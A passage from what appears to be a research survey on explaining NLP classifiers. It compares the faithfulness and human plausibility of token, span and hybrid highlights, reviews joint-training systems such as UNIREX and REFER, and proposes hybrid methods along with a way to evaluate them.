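| Any gap lowers the probability to zero | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Each score divided by the best possible for its type | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Token F1, if annotators marked both verb phrases | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Token F1, if annotators marked only the two verbs | 0.67 | 0.67 |

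A penalty for each gap exaggerates the trade-off. The tokens leave four gaps and the spans only two, so their difference in comprehensiveness grows from 0.18 to 0.28. Two explanations that removed equally important evidence would appear to differ by 0.10. The annotators' habit of marking whole phrases has a larger effect. If they had marked only "sleeping" and "running", the two explanations would have the same F1, and the tokens would be better overall.

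A real trade-off won't show up in the scores if the model changes its label whenever any text is removed, because every highlight then looks fully comprehensive. Normalising each type of explanation separately can also hide the trade-off. The best possible comprehensiveness for spans of at least two tokens is 0.57, so the verb phrases reach 96% of their maximum. This shows that the method chose well among spans, but not how much comprehensiveness was lost by restricting the choice to spans. A softened test that doesn't control how much text it removes could also hide this loss if the span method happened to produce higher scores on average.

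In the benchmark of Sun and colleagues, errors that exaggerate the trade-off are a greater concern than errors that hide it. Scattered gaps and annotated phrases are part of the benchmark's design, whereas only a model as extreme as the wrapper would hide the trade-off completely. Averaging over uneven steps may favor spans on comprehensiveness, which would understate the trade-off, but token attributions and token pairs still won every comparison on that score. Their lead might shrink if the model were trained on masked text. The spans' lead on agreement is less secure, because it depends on a reference that gives credit for whole phrases whether or not readers care about the extra words.

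## Training a model to give explanations that are both

Most of the methods compared explain a model that already exists, so a comprehensive highlight can only be as plausible as the words that model relies on. Another approach is to train the model and its highlights together. Chan and colleagues, whose user study showed how agreement can mislead, built UNIREX to do this. They wanted the model to stay accurate and its highlights to be comprehensive, sufficient and similar to human ones.

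### How UNIREX works

UNIREX has two parts. A task model predicts the label, and an extractor gives every token a score. During training, the system selects the top-scored tokens at each of ERASER's five cut-offs, from 1% to 50%. For each selection, the task model reads the full text, then the text without the selected tokens, then the selected tokens alone. Training adjusts both parts to reduce a weighted sum of four penalties, called losses:

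L = L_task + α_c × L_comp + α_s × L_suff + α_p × L_plaus

L_task penalises wrong labels. L_comp penalises the task model for staying confident when the highlighted tokens are removed, and L_suff penalises it for losing confidence when given only those tokens. L_plaus penalises the extractor for scores that differ from the human highlight. The weights α set the importance of each goal, and the researchers tried values from 0.5 to 1.

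Let CE be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label, so that a low probability means a high CE. Then

L_comp = max(−m, CE(full text) − CE(text without the highlight)) + m

Suppose the margin m is 1 and the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the full text. The loss is 0.59 if removing the highlight lowers that probability to 0.6, and zero if removing it lowers the probability to 0.3. The margin keeps training from pushing the probability down indefinitely.

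Each token is either selected or not, so a tiny change in one score usually leaves the selection unchanged. Ordinary training therefore can't use the comprehensiveness and sufficiency losses to update the extractor. Chan and colleagues built two versions, in which each loss updates different parts of the model.

| Loss | Two separate models | Shared encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Task model | Encoder and prediction layer |
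| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Task model | Encoder and prediction layer |
| Agreement with human highlights | Extractor | Encoder and scoring layer |

In the version with separate models, the extractor learns only to imitate annotators. By default it receives the text but not the predicted label, so it would mark the same words in a review whether the task model predicted positive or negative. Its highlights become more comprehensive only because the task model learns to depend on the marked words. In the other version, the extractor and task model share an encoder, the network that turns text into internal representations, so every loss affects the representations used for both the prediction and the highlight.

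### A combined score that depends on the competition

To compare methods on several goals at once, Chan and colleagues introduced Normalized Relative Gain (NRG). It places each raw score z between the worst and best scores among the methods compared:

NRG(z) = (z − worst) / (best − worst)

They average comprehensiveness and sufficiency into a faithfulness score, and token F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve into a plausibility score. The combined score is the average of faithfulness, plausibility and task performance.

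Adding a poor method to the comparison can change which good method scores highest. If we leave out two of the weaker attribution methods, DeepLIFT and gradients multiplied by the input, the shared version of UNIREX beats the separate version by 0.873 to 0.870 on SST, a set of film review snippets. If we add DeepLIFT back, the separate version leads by 0.896 to 0.891. DeepLIFT's very poor sufficiency stretches the sufficiency scale, so the shared version's advantage in sufficiency counts for less. Similarly, when *REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) rescored UNIREX among a different set of methods, the shared version's combined score on e-SNLI fell from 0.864 to 0.838, although its raw results were the same.

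UNIREX outperformed the strongest competing method, A2R+P, by 32.9% on average over five datasets. In A2R+P, one component selects words and another predicts the label from those words alone.

| Average NRG | Faithfulness | Plausibility | Task performance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIREX, shared encoder | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| A2R+P | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.62 |

UNIREX's whole lead over A2R+P comes from task performance. UNIREX correctly answered 62% of the questions in CoS-E, a common-sense quiz, while A2R+P answered 21%. A2R+P has a higher faithfulness score because its predictor receives only the words in the explanation, which makes its sufficiency perfect by design. Its raw comprehensiveness averages 0.15, compared with 0.31 for UNIREX.

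### Separate results for the two goals

The raw scores are more informative. Each cell below gives comprehensiveness, then token F1. Movies contains long film reviews, and MultiRC tests reading comprehension.

| | Integrated gradients, ordinary model | Separate models, no faithfulness losses | Separate models, all losses | Shared encoder, all losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.119, 0.51 | 0.142, 0.72 | 0.319, 0.73 | 0.302, 0.71 |
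| Movies | 0.134, 0.36 | 0.024, 0.90 | 0.283, 0.89 | 0.313, 0.86 |
| CoS-E | 0.216, 0.48 | 0.180, 0.70 | 0.293, 0.70 | 0.390, 0.69 |
| MultiRC | 0.162, 0.42 | 0.127, 0.78 | 0.135, 0.78 | 0.198, 0.78 |
| e-SNLI | 0.308, 0.38 | 0.311, 0.78 | 0.335, 0.78 | 0.353, 0.77 |

With a shared encoder, training raised both scores above those of integrated gradients on every dataset, and task performance fell by at most 1.5 points. The shared version's explanations were more comprehensive than the separate version's on four of the five datasets, and the two sets of explanations matched human annotations about equally well.

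The baseline is weak, however. Chan and colleagues computed integrated gradients in only three steps to limit computation. On SST, 50 steps raised comprehensiveness from 0.119 to 0.265 and 1,000 steps raised it to 0.278, so most of UNIREX's apparent advantage in comprehensiveness disappears. Its advantage in agreement remains, since token F1 was only 0.53 even with 1,000 steps.

Some conflict between the goals also remains after training. The researchers trained another version for faithfulness alone, with integrated gradients choosing the words. Its comprehensiveness was 0.505 on both Movies and MultiRC, compared with 0.313 and 0.198 for the shared version, but its token F1 was only 0.36 and 0.44. On the three datasets with shorter texts, the shared version was slightly more comprehensive than the faithfulness-only version, so imitating people did not visibly reduce comprehensiveness there.

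### Changing the explanation and changing the model

The results for separate models trained without the faithfulness losses are the most relevant to explaining an existing model. There, the task model learned only from labels, as an ordinary classifier does, and the other model learned to imitate human highlights. These highlights averaged 0.157 for comprehensiveness. Adding the faithfulness losses raised the average to 0.273 because the task model changed to fit the highlights. The highlights stayed about as human-like, with token F1 never changing by more than about 0.01.

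UNIREX therefore shows that developers can build a model whose highlights score well on both measures, but it doesn't show that an existing model's reasons can be explained plausibly. On SST, explanations of the ordinary classifier show a clear trade-off. The imitated highlights have a comprehensiveness of 0.142 and a token F1 of 0.72, while integrated gradients with 1,000 steps has 0.278 and 0.53. A bank that wants to know why its current model refused a loan would learn little from a retrained model that refuses loans for reasons people find more plausible. If the bank hasn't deployed a model yet, the retrained one may be the better choice.

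Even a change to the model may be superficial. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained sentiment classifiers with a loss that pushed one method's attributions towards human highlights, then checked whether other methods' attributions also changed. They measured agreement with the highlights on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is chance. When they guided the attention weights in the top layer, agreement for those weights rose from 35.6 to 78.6. Agreement for DecompX, a method that follows information through all the layers, barely changed, from 58.5 to 58.4. They conclude that the model kept using words outside the highlights in its lower layers, which the loss did not measure.

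The researchers could make the model rely more on human-marked words only by guiding a method that covers every layer and forcing its loss close to the minimum. When they guided attention rollout, which combines attention across layers, a version of DecompX's agreement with the human-marked words rose from 57.5 to 81.3, while the classifier's F1 on SST fell from 94.4 to 91.1. The researchers ran no deletion tests, but agreement among several attribution methods is better evidence of a real change than improvement in one method.

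### Whether the model learns to react to missing words

UNIREX's comprehensiveness loss directly trains the model to lose confidence when words are missing. Suppose the extractor highlights "great" in a review that also contains "superb". Without "great", the review is still clearly positive, but the loss penalises the task model for a confident positive prediction. The model could reduce the loss by relying more on "great". It could also learn to be less confident on any text with words missing, which would be a milder version of the wrapper that inflated comprehensiveness.

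Three of the researchers' tests on SST suggest that the second effect is at least partly responsible. When they trained the shared version without the sufficiency loss, comprehensiveness rose from 0.302 to 0.350, but keeping only the highlighted words lowered the probability by 0.310, compared with 0.113 when they used both losses. If the model had only come to rely on the highlighted words, the probability should have stayed high when the input contained just those words.

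In the other two tests, the researchers replaced the extractor with fixed scores and trained the task model to fit them. Human highlights reached a comprehensiveness of 0.232, and inverted highlights, which favour the words that annotators did not mark, reached 0.242. Random scores reached 0.171, more than three-step integrated gradients on an ordinary model. The inverted highlights had poor sufficiency, at 0.357, so the model had apparently not learned to base its predictions on those words. The researchers don't report a test of random scores on an ordinary model, which would show how much of the 0.171 came from training.

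The sufficiency loss limits this problem because the model has to stay confident when given only the highlight, which is also missing words. But it may also teach the model to treat short fragments as reliable. Neither loss requires the model to respond sensibly to a complete, natural sentence that never contained the highlighted words.

### Few highlights, new tasks and human readers

UNIREX needs few human highlights. With highlights for only 0.5% of the SST training texts (about 35), the area under the precision-recall curve was still around 0.75, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 with all the highlights and 0.50 for three-step integrated gradients. Every training batch includes annotated texts, so the system is trained on those few examples repeatedly.

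Chan and colleagues also applied the systems trained on SST to other datasets without further training. The table gives comprehensiveness.

| | Yelp reviews | Amazon reviews | Hate speech | Offensive speech | Irony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, three steps | 0.069 | 0.076 | 0.135 | 0.097 | 0.128 |
| UNIREX, separate models | 0.265 | 0.232 | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.149 |
| UNIREX, shared encoder | 0.175 | 0.147 | 0.110 | 0.087 | 0.091 |

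The advantage carried over to other reviews, but much less to new tasks. On those, the separate version's lead was smaller than the standard deviation of its own scores, and the shared version fell behind integrated gradients. Sufficiency transferred better. Both versions scored 0.115 or less there, compared with about 0.25 for integrated gradients. The highlights may have remained faithful, or the model may have learned to be confident about any short fragment.

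In the user study, people also had to guess the model's label from the text and highlight. They were right 83.6% of the time with UNIREX highlights, 81.2% with human highlights, and 92.0% with no highlight. In the last two conditions, the right answer was the review's correct label. The human highlights therefore made people worse at judging the same reviews, which shows that a sensible-looking highlight can still distract the reader.

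### Later joint training

Ghasemi Madani and Minervini's system, REFER, removes one of UNIREX's main limitations by letting the faithfulness losses train the extractor too. It does this by estimating how small changes to the token scores would alter which tokens are selected.

| Comprehensiveness, token F1 | CoS-E | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| REFER, trained for faithfulness only | 0.280, 0.38 | 0.305, 0.44 |
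| REFER, trained for both | 0.121, 0.69 | 0.309, 0.81 |
| UNIREX, shared encoder | 0.390, 0.69 | 0.353, 0.77 |

Adding human highlights nearly doubled agreement on e-SNLI without reducing comprehensiveness. On CoS-E, it cut comprehensiveness by more than half, and the researchers report a slight inverse relationship between plausibility and faithfulness on that dataset. REFER improves on UNIREX mainly in sufficiency, which fell from 0.356 to 0.040 on e-SNLI. REFER's highlights still resembled human ones when its label was wrong, with a token F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.80 when its label was correct. As with A2R+P, some of these highlights probably support a label that the model did not predict.

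More recent work also finds that agreement is easier to train than comprehensiveness. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) trained attention weights to match human highlights. As the weight on this goal rose from 0 to 100, an overlap-based F1 score rose from 0.019 to 0.572. At the setting the researchers chose, comprehensiveness was 0.417, which was competitive with other attention-based methods but lower than LIME's score on a BERT model. Kamp and colleagues' 2025 study of sufficiency also found that training attention on human highlights improved predictions in some cases but not in others.

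UNIREX and REFER select individual tokens, whereas *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2021) uses whole sentences. Its model learns to select the sentences that annotators marked, and an additional reward favours selections that preserve the label when kept and change it when removed. The next table compares training with and without this reward.

| | Labels changed by removing the selected sentences (%) | F1 with human-marked sentences |
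|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 14.9 → 16.4 | 93.9 → 93.3 |
| MultiRC | 30.8 → 33.0 | 78.3 → 78.6 |
| Movies | 7.8 → 8.7 | 73.8 → 74.9 |

Both scores rose on two datasets, but only slightly. The human annotations were essential. Without them, the same reward raised agreement on Movies from 50.0 to 64.6 but lowered it on FEVER from 56.1 to 51.6 and on MultiRC from 34.8 to 24.4. Even after training, removing the selected sentences left most labels unchanged, partly because other sentences often contained enough evidence for the same answer.

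## Designing a method that combines token scores with spans

Someone explaining a model already in use can't retrain it, so they need a better way to choose the highlighted text. Token attributions and span pairs did best on different measures in the benchmark, so it seems natural to combine them in one highlight. Sun and colleagues suggested this when they published the benchmark, but they didn't say how to do it. Sun's doctoral thesis of July 2026 still lists combining the different forms of highlight as future work, alongside learning from human feedback and basing highlights on the model's internal workings.

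### Published methods that come close

The simplest way to score a phrase is to add up the scores of its tokens. Ray Choudhury and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Sikdar and colleagues that starts with the numbers in each token's embedding and works up to words, phrases and the whole sentence. Phrases that follow the grammar are easy to read, but sums favour long phrases, just as they favour long span pairs. In the example of the sleeping and running man, "is sleeping" has a total effect of 0.30, "sleeping on a bench" has 0.41, and the entire premise also has 0.41.

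*Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models* (2020) groups words by how the model uses them together instead of by grammar. It builds a tree by merging neighbouring words or phrases that interact strongly. A person would not always choose the resulting phrases. For two older types of language model, the trees often contained small units with a preposition or an article, such as "vacation in". Ray Choudhury and colleagues also object that all such trees capture interactions only between neighbouring spans. A tree over a premise and a hypothesis can't link "sleeping" directly to "running" without including the words in between.

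*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) combines word scores from LIME, integrated gradients and a new method called CAP. It puts the scores on a common scale and gives each word either the mean or the maximum of its three scores. CAP prompts a large language model with a list of all the possible labels, masks random words in the input, and measures how the model's answer changes. Listing the labels is meant to help identify words that distinguish similar labels. For example, "check" distinguishes a request to check an alarm from a request to set one, while "alarm" appears in both.

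The fused scores serve as training targets for a small classifier, not as explanations for a reader. Comprehensiveness here is the drop in probability divided by the original probability. On Banking77, a set of customer messages to a bank, the classifier's comprehensiveness was 68.2% after training on all three sets of scores and 68.0% after training on CAP alone. On Clinc150, a set of requests to a digital assistant, with five training examples per label, it was 70.6% with all three sets, 71.2% with LIME alone, and 73.7% with CAP and LIME, so adding the third set to CAP and LIME made the result worse. Each figure comes from a differently trained classifier, so the comparison doesn't show that fused scores explain any one model better. The study did not test plausibility.

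When fusion is used to explain an existing model, it also can't recover an effect that none of its sources measured. In the review containing "great", "superb" and "moving", both single-word removal and Shapley values rank "moving" first. If we scale each method's scores to add up to 1, the three words' mean scores across the two methods are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.69, and their maximum scores are 0.31, 0.31 and 1. "Moving" comes first either way, although "great" and "superb" are the most comprehensive pair. The sources should also describe the same model. In this study, LIME and CAP scored words for Llama 3 8B, and integrated gradients scored them for RoBERTa. Combining these scores is reasonable for training but would make a confusing explanation of either model.

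### Highlights as a guide for written explanations

Two systems use highlights to guide explanations in prose. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced one of them, G-TEx, in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*. They first train a model to predict labels and extract highlights from its attention weights. They then connect the highlighted tokens in a graph, add a network layer that passes information along those connections, and train the resulting model to write a label and an explanation.

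To test faithfulness, the researchers insert random adjectives into the input. If an adjective changes the predicted label but the new explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation counts as unfaithful. The table gives the percentage of all examples with at least one such failure, so lower is better. In ComVE, the model decides which of two statements contradicts common sense.

| Unfaithful explanations (%) | e-SNLI, T5 | e-SNLI, BART | ComVE, T5 | ComVE, BART |
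|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 17.7 | 22.5 | 69.0 | 70.5 |
| Tokens | 11.1 | 14.8 | 57.5 | 58.3 |
| Token pairs | 11.0 | 15.7 | 76.9 | 68.1 |
| Span pairs | 10.1 | 14.6 | 76.4 | 63.8 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that pairs work better when a task depends on relations between two texts, and that tokens work better otherwise. The claim about tokens is well supported. Every ComVE input begins with the same question, so a pair has to link a word in the statements to a word in a fixed instruction, and with T5, highlighting these pairs worked worse than using no highlights. The claim about pairs has weaker support, because span pairs beat tokens on e-SNLI by one point at most, and the results for T5 with span pairs varied by about two points between training runs. The amount of highlighted text also differed, because the researchers used only the top-scoring tokens and token pairs but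 every span pair. They did not test the forms of highlight in combination. The ComVE results are a reason not to require span pairs in every task when designing a hybrid method.

The other system, CLUE, explains why a model is uncertain about a claim when it has several pieces of evidence. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, extract span pairs with the Louvain method and have GPT-4o label each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. One version of CLUE puts the three strongest pairs in the prompt. The second also steers the model toward those pairs by cutting the attention that 100 attention heads give to all other text to 1% of its usual weight before rescaling.

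Faithfulness here is the correlation between how much an inserted word changes the model's uncertainty and whether the explanation mentions that word. The first row below shows faithfulness averaged over three models and two datasets. The other rows show the average rank people gave each version, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

| | No extracted spans | Spans in the prompt | Spans in the prompt, with steering |
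|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | −0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Helpfulness (lower is better) | 2.03 | 1.89 | 1.87 |
| Consistency with the input (lower is better) | 1.88 | 1.78 | 1.82 |
| Overall quality (lower is better) | 1.97 | 1.91 | 1.93 |

Steering was more faithful than prompting alone in all six combinations of model and dataset, although the correlations are small. The researchers see a mild trade-off because people preferred the prompted explanations overall. Sun's thesis describes the prompted explanations as more helpful, but the ranks slightly favour steering on helpfulness. These differences between the two versions mean little because only 12 people took part, and their agreement with one another was below 0.1 in 16 of 20 comparisons, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

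CLUE's errors are useful for designing a hybrid. The researchers inspected 150 of its span pairs and found that 35 contained a span that was incomplete or too vague, such as "D" instead of "vitamin D", or "is not". GPT-4o labelled 21 of the 150 pairs wrongly. In 12 of those cases it called an agreeing pair unrelated, typically because one of the spans was incomplete. The final explanations mentioned 13 of the 21 mislabelled pairs. Adding "vitamin" to "D" uses one more token and could keep an error from reaching the reader. The researchers suggest changing the clustering step to favour complete units of meaning.

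### The example with six tokens

In the example of the sleeping and running man, a six-token budget has room for "bench" and "park" as well as the two verb phrases the annotators marked.

| Highlight | Comprehensiveness | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tokens: sleeping, running, bench, park, on, in | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Spans: "is sleeping on", "is running in" | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Spans: "sleeping on a bench", "is running" | 0.66 | 0.60 |
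| Spans: "is sleeping", "is running", "a bench" | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Hybrid: "is sleeping", "is running", bench, park | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The hybrid has twice the F1 of the separate tokens. No highlight of six tokens can have a higher F1, because the annotators marked only four. The hybrid's comprehensiveness is only 0.02 lower, because the two auxiliaries replace "on" and "in", which contribute 0.01 each.

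The hybrid's advantage over spans depends on which spans it is compared with. Its comprehensiveness is 0.16 higher than that of "is sleeping on" and "is running in", but only 0.08 higher than that of the best-chosen spans with the same F1. An existing span method could produce the same highlight. In the earlier illustration, Louvain put "bench" and "park" in a group of their own, as one-token spans. A hybrid would be useful when the clustering misses such words or surrounds them with filler.

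The example also favours hybrids because it assumes that token effects are additive, that the token scores measure them exactly, and that the method finds the annotators' phrase boundaries. Most importantly, it assumes that the annotators marked the auxiliaries. If they had marked only "sleeping" and "running", all five highlights would have an F1 of 0.50, and the separate tokens would be the best choice. If they had marked "sleeping on a bench" and "running in the park", the separate tokens would have an F1 of 0.86 and the hybrid 0.57, so the tokens would be better on both measures. A hybrid helps only when its phrases resemble the ones people choose and the words added to complete those phrases replace words of little value.

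The four designs below are proposals, and the only figures for them come from this invented example. Each produces a highlight for an existing model without retraining it.

### Proposal: grow a phrase around each strong token

This design starts with token scores and uses grammar to complete the highlighted words:

1. Score every token with a method such as Shapley values.
2. Use a parser to divide the text into phrases.
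3. Take the highest-scoring token that the highlight doesn't yet cover, and add the smallest phrase of two or more words that contains it. If the phrase doesn't fit in the remaining budget, add the token alone.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Beyond the token scores, the method would need only a parse, which requires no further runs of the model. It would also repair fragments such as "D", provided the parser treats "vitamin D" as a phrase.

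The outcome depends heavily on what counts as a phrase. If the parser produces short units, "sleeping" expands to "is sleeping", "running" to "is running" and "bench" to "a bench", which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.65 and an F1 of 0.80. If it produces nested grammatical phrases, the smallest phrase around "sleeping" may be "sleeping on a bench". That phrase uses four tokens, so "running" and "park" have to be selected as single tokens. Comprehensiveness rises to 0.74, but F1 falls to 0.40, the same as for the separate tokens.

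The most likely failure is that the method makes a bad token score look reasonable. If integrated gradients give a high score to a "the" that the model ignores, expanding it to "the ships" turns an obvious error into a plausible reason. Expanding tokens into phrases may not improve agreement either, since the results of Kamp and colleagues suggest that attribution methods often pick the wrong phrase, not just the wrong word within it. The design therefore needs good token scores. A sensible precaution is to mask each completed phrase and discard it if the prediction hardly changes, which takes one model run per phrase. This check would also discard phrases whose evidence appears elsewhere in the text, so if such redundancy is common, the method should mark phrases that fail the check as doubtful instead of discarding them.

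### Proposal: choose phrases by their effect per token

Instead of relying on token scores, a method can mask whole phrases and measure what happens. Let R be the highlight so far, s a candidate phrase and C the comprehensiveness. Then

gain per token = [C(R with s added) − C(R)] / number of new tokens in s

The method starts with an empty highlight. It repeatedly adds the phrase with the highest gain per token that fits in the budget, then recalculates the gains of the remaining phrases, until no phrase fits. Recalculating matters because a phrase may add little once the highlight contains similar evidence, or much more once its synonym has been removed from the input.

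In the example, removing "is sleeping" lowers the probability by 0.15 per token, removing "is running" by 0.125, and removing "a bench" by 0.05. The method chooses these three phrases, for a comprehensiveness of 0.65 and an F1 of 0.80. Dividing each phrase's effect by its length keeps the phrases short. If the method ranked phrases by their total effect, it would first choose "sleeping on a bench", at 0.41, and then have room only for "is running", for a comprehensiveness of 0.66 and an F1 of 0.60.

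Candidate spans have to contain at least two tokens, or the method will nearly always select single words. When the effects of words are additive, the average effect of the words in a phrase can't exceed the effect of its strongest word. For example, "sleeping" alone has a gain of 0.30 per token, twice that of "is sleeping". In real models, too, short human-annotated spans for antonyms had a larger effect per token than long ones.

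This design detects joint effects. If the two synonyms appear together as "great and superb", masking the phrase lowers the probability by 0.40, or 0.13 per token. The design still misses the joint effect of synonyms in different sentences.

The number of runs rises quickly with the length of the text. Choosing three phrases from 12 candidates takes at most 12 + 11 + 10 = 33 runs, while choosing 30 from a passage with 400 candidates would take about 11,600. Keeping only the 50 phrases with the highest total token scores would reduce this to about 1,100, but it could discard phrases like "great and superb" if the token scores came from removing one word at a time.

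This method searches for whatever lowers the probability, so it may choose phrases whose removal merely disrupts the model. Restricting the candidates to complete phrases should at least prevent the unreadable fragments that a legal expert rejected in the study of court cases, but it can't ensure that the chosen phrases are sensible reasons.

### Proposal: add the strongest remaining tokens to the best spans

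This design fills part of the budget with the highest-ranked spans, from Louvain or either of the previous designs, and the rest with the highest-scoring tokens outside those spans. A developer can adjust the share for spans. The next table shows its effect in the example.

| Tokens reserved for spans | Highlight | Comprehensiveness | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | sleeping, running, bench, park, on, in | 0.75 | 0.40 |
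| 2 | "is sleeping", running, bench, park, on | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 4 | "is sleeping", "is running", bench, park | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 6 | "is sleeping", "is running", "a bench" | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The first two spans each lower comprehensiveness by 0.01 and raise F1 by 0.20. The third lowers comprehensiveness by 0.08 without raising F1, because the annotators didn't mark "a bench". With a total budget of four tokens, no share reserved for spans does best on both measures. Reserving two tokens for a span selects "is sleeping", "running" and "bench", with a comprehensiveness of 0.65 and an F1 of 0.75, which is between the results for tokens alone (0.73 and 0.50) and spans alone (0.55 and 1.00). The best share will depend on the task and the budget, so developers should choose it using examples that they don't use to report results. On a task like ComVE, the best share for span pairs may well be zero.

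The method needs scores for both tokens and spans. With attention weights, scoring both takes almost no extra computation. With Shapley values, the same sample of masked inputs can be used for both, because computing the value of one token given another uses only the inputs in which the second token is visible.

The added tokens are likely to repeat evidence in the spans, because ordinary token scores ignore what the spans already contain. The method might then use its remaining budget on words that add nothing and miss a word such as "superb", whose effect appears only when the span containing "great" is masked. Masking the spans first and rescoring the remaining tokens solves this, but it roughly doubles the computation for the token scores, and the second set of scores comes from text that is already incomplete.

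Isolated words may also make the highlight harder to use, as they did when Hong and Roth added tokens to highlighted sentences. Their explanations listed the tokens separately in a template, so combining tokens and spans in a single highlight might avoid the problem. In tasks with two texts, linking "bench" to "park" would preserve the relation that makes these words relevant. The method could add such words as a pair when both have high scores, and add tokens individually otherwise.

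This design seems the best to try first among those that choose which text to highlight. Unlike choosing phrases by their effect, it can highlight strong single words, and it depends less on the parser than growing phrases does. It also includes token-only and span-only highlights as special cases, so a developer can check whether combining them helps. It should complete any clipped spans before using the rest of the budget, because CLUE's spans were often fragments.

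### Proposal: shade the tokens inside each span

The last design gives each span a light background and shades each token within it according to its score. In "is sleeping", the reader would see one phrase with a dark "sleeping" and a pale "is". Including "is" makes the phrase easier to read, and the pale shading keeps it from looking like part of the reason for the prediction.

Shading could also expose some misleading highlights. In the review that a model classifies as negative because it mentions Iran, accurate shading would make "Iran" dark and the complaint about the film's length pale, even if the highlight included both.

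Once a method has chosen the spans and scored the tokens, shading requires no more runs of the model. It also doesn't change comprehensiveness or F1, as long as every visible word counts as highlighted. "Is sleeping", "is running" and "a bench" still score 0.65 and 0.80, however dark the verbs are. Shading is therefore best added to one of the other designs rather than used as a substitute for choosing better text.

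If this method fails, it will probably be because the shading is wrong or people misread it. If the token scores come from removing one word at a time, "great and superb" would look unimportant. The background could show the effect of masking the entire span, which is 0.40, while the shading shows the effects of single words. A strong background with pale words would then mean that the words matter together but can replace each other. This is accurate but much harder to read than ordinary coloured words, and people might conclude that the phrase is only partly relevant. A short label beside the span, such as "either word is enough", would probably be clearer when the masking results support it.

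## How a combined method should be assessed

The hybrid designs have so far worked only in an invented example. A real test has to compare a hybrid with the token method and the span method it combines, because a hybrid that does no better than one of them isn't worth the extra computation. Hong and Roth made such a comparison for sentences and tokens, but only on simulatability and without equal budgets.

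Evaluators should write down their choices about the test before they see any results. Shanklin and colleagues break tests of faithfulness into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the model's output counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that these choices don't follow from the idea of faithfulness, so evaluators have to justify them by what the explanation is for. A lender that can list only a few reasons for refusing credit needs a method that works when explanations are short, while a developer looking for every irrelevant cue needs one that works when they are long.

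### The main comparison

The main test has four steps.

1. Fine-tune a classifier and check its accuracy on the inputs that have human highlights. Ray Choudhury and colleagues found that two of their six models scored 86.2% and 87.2% on a full test set but only 68.9% and 46.8% on the annotated examples. Explanations of a model that fails on these inputs reveal little about whether good reasons can be comprehensive.
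2. Compute one set of token scores and one set of span scores, and build all three highlights from them. Otherwise, a hybrid might win only because it started from better scores.
3. Set several token budgets, such as 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of the text. At each budget, let the span method choose the whole spans that fit, then give the token method and the hybrid the same number of distinct tokens. Spans often can't fill a budget exactly, but the other two methods can add single tokens to match them.
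4. Mask every highlight in the same way, and record comprehensiveness, sufficiency and agreement for each input. Keep the results for each label separate, in case the model defaults to "neutral".

If possible, the classifier should also have been trained on randomly masked text, so that a drop in probability is more likely to reflect lost evidence.

The example of the sleeping and running man shows why one budget isn't enough. The hybrid in the next table reserves up to two-thirds of the budget for spans and fills the rest with the strongest remaining tokens. Each cell gives comprehensiveness, then token F1.

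| Token budget | Tokens | Spans | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55, 0.67 | 0.30, 0.67 | 0.55, 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.73, 0.50 | 0.55, 1.00 | 0.65, 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.75, 0.40 | 0.65, 0.80 | 0.73, 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.75, 0.42 | 0.73, 0.67 | 0.75, 0.67 |

With eight tokens, the token method has to include two words that have no effect, and the table averages over the possible choices. A study that tested only eight tokens would rank the hybrid first, but one that tested only four would find no clear winner.

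### Plotting the two scores

Plotting each method as a point, with comprehensiveness on one axis and agreement on the other, makes these differences easy to see. Each budget has its own plot. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. The methods that no other method dominates form the Pareto frontier, and the choice among them depends on what the user needs. Resck and colleagues use the same idea to weigh a classifier's performance against the plausibility of its explanations.

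In the example, no method dominates another at four tokens. At six, the hybrid dominates the span method but not the token method, which still scores 0.02 higher on comprehensiveness. At eight, the hybrid dominates both. Real results contain noise, so the team should decide in advance how large a loss it will ignore.

The plot should also include a straight line between the two parent methods. Choosing randomly between the token highlight and the span highlight for each input, with equal probability, would give average scores at the middle of that line. With four tokens, the midpoint is 0.64 for comprehensiveness and 0.75 for F1, so the hybrid's 0.65 and 0.75 are barely better than choosing at random. With six tokens, the midpoint is 0.70 and 0.60, and the hybrid is well above it.

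Averaging the two scores hides this information, as these invented results show.

| | Comprehensiveness | Agreement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Spans | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Hybrid A | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Hybrid B | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Hybrid B has the highest average but is less comprehensive than either of the methods it combines. Hybrid A is much closer to what a combined method is meant to achieve, because its comprehensiveness is only 0.02 below the tokens' and its agreement only 0.04 below the spans'. Normalized Relative Gain, the combined score from UNIREX, has the further problem that adding a poor method to the comparison can change which method ranks first.

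### Baselines and ablations

Three baselines help show how much of a score comes from explaining the model. Random tokens, equal in number to the hybrid's, show the score expected by chance. Random spans, matching the hybrid's in number and length, show how much comes from simply choosing adjacent tokens. Syntactic phrases, chosen by a fixed rule without running the model, show how closely a method can match human highlights by following grammar. In the example, these baselines would score as follows with four tokens:

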